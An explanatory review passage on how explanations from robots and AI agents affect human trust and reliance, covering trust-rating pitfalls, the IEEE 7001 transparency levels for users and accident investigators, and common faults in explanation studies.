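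If software tidies an agent's reasoning into a fluent summary, it could therefore remove a contradiction that might have alerted the reader. The experiment concerned answers to questions, so researchers would need to repeat it with agents that act. But the risk is similar when a supervisor reads an agent's justification for a plan before deciding whether to approve it.

Explanations and sources can also make users less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), which examines clarifying questions from language models. Fewer questions might mean that users have understood, or that they have stopped checking. Researchers can tell the difference by including wrong answers and recording whether users catch them.

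### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction are not enough

A trust rating is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the agent is. In the scouting experiment, people gave the faulty robot a trust rating of 6.15 when it reported its confidence, almost the same as the 6.18 they gave the perfect robot with the same type of explanation. With the faulty robot, people who got this explanation made far better decisions than those who got none. Wang and colleagues suggest that they trusted the robot more because its explanations had made it more useful, although the ratings alone make that trust look misplaced.

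The bottle experiment has a related problem. Everyone saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, yet trust ratings differed by about 11 points between people who saw both displays and people who saw no explanation. The paper treats higher trust as better, but it doesn't compare the ratings with how often the robot opened that bottle. If the robot usually failed, higher trust would be worse calibrated.

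People may not notice changes in their own trust, either. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing another task. The way people divided their attention showed changes in trust that they didn't report in surveys. A warehouse study could similarly record how often the colleague looks up from the trolley to check the robot.

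People can even be more satisfied with the less useful design. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which prompting people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance but received lower ratings. In the invented example, people might prefer X because it makes each decision feel easy, while Y makes them stop and check. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may switch off an explanation that annoys them, but ratings can't replace a count of what people did.

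### IEEE 7001 as an acceptance standard

Buyers and regulators can't run a full experiment on every agent, but they can check it against the list of features in *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), also known as IEEE 7001. This technical standard from IEEE, a professional association of engineers, applies to robots and to software such as medical diagnosis systems.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It sets separate requirements for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. In shortened form, the draft requirements for robots include:

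| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation as the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
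| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the users' levels aren't, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having an interactive manual. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes how simple event recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. Level 4 for investigators fills that gap.

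A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and say that a manufacturer should give the level for each group. Their example is a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals, which needs levels 1 and 2 for users, because it has few behaviours to explain, and level 3 for investigators. For a robot that can injure people or changes its behaviour as it learns, a buyer might ask for level 4 for investigators.

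The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to its audience. But an assessor checks whether a feature is present, not whether it improves anyone's decisions. Winfield and colleagues say one difficulty in writing the standard is that explanations can make people overconfident.

A buyer can cover this gap by adding tests to the contract. For the warehouse robot, the buyer might require level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, no false explanations in a sample of 300, correct predictions from staff in at least 80% of new cases, and fewer errors accepted by people who see explanations than by a group who don't. The right thresholds depend on how serious a mistake would be.

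IEEE approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, and its working group has no current projects.

### Common faults in studies of explanations

Many studies show people videos instead of letting them work with the agent. Videos are cheap and give everyone the same experience, but viewers don't have to do a task themselves, such as steering a trolley, or deal with the consequences of a wrong guess. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) used both methods to evaluate a firefighting robot. Some people worked with it in person, while non-experts and firefighting experts judged recordings. In a separate simulation, Verhagen found early evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an agent. Video studies may therefore misjudge how well a team would learn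 to work together.

In short studies, researchers can mistake a first impression for a lasting effect. Rosenthal and Carter found that people who received an explanation initially responded to the robot differently from those who didn't, but after several trials both groups trusted it equally. An effect that disappears within a session may still be valuable for visitors, who meet the robot once. For permanent staff, researchers should measure again after days or weeks.

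A study can't detect over-reliance if the agent never fails. In the scouting experiment by Wang and colleagues, explanations had a large benefit when the robot was faulty but made no significant difference when it was always right, so testing only the reliable robot would have missed the benefit. Over-reliance is also harder to detect when failures are rare. An agent that errs 5% of the time makes one mistake in 20 cases on average, so researchers need many participants or long sessions to see whether people catch the mistakes. They can add errors, but people may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

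Studies also often compare a long explanation with none, which can't show whether a shorter message would work as well. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the robot's one-sentence confidence level and its longer list of sensor readings. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result gives designers a reason to try the short version first. Comparisons should also keep the timing the same. In the bottle experiment, the text came after the video while the displays ran alongside it, so the higher trust ratings for planned steps could come from the extra detail or from seeing each step as it happened.
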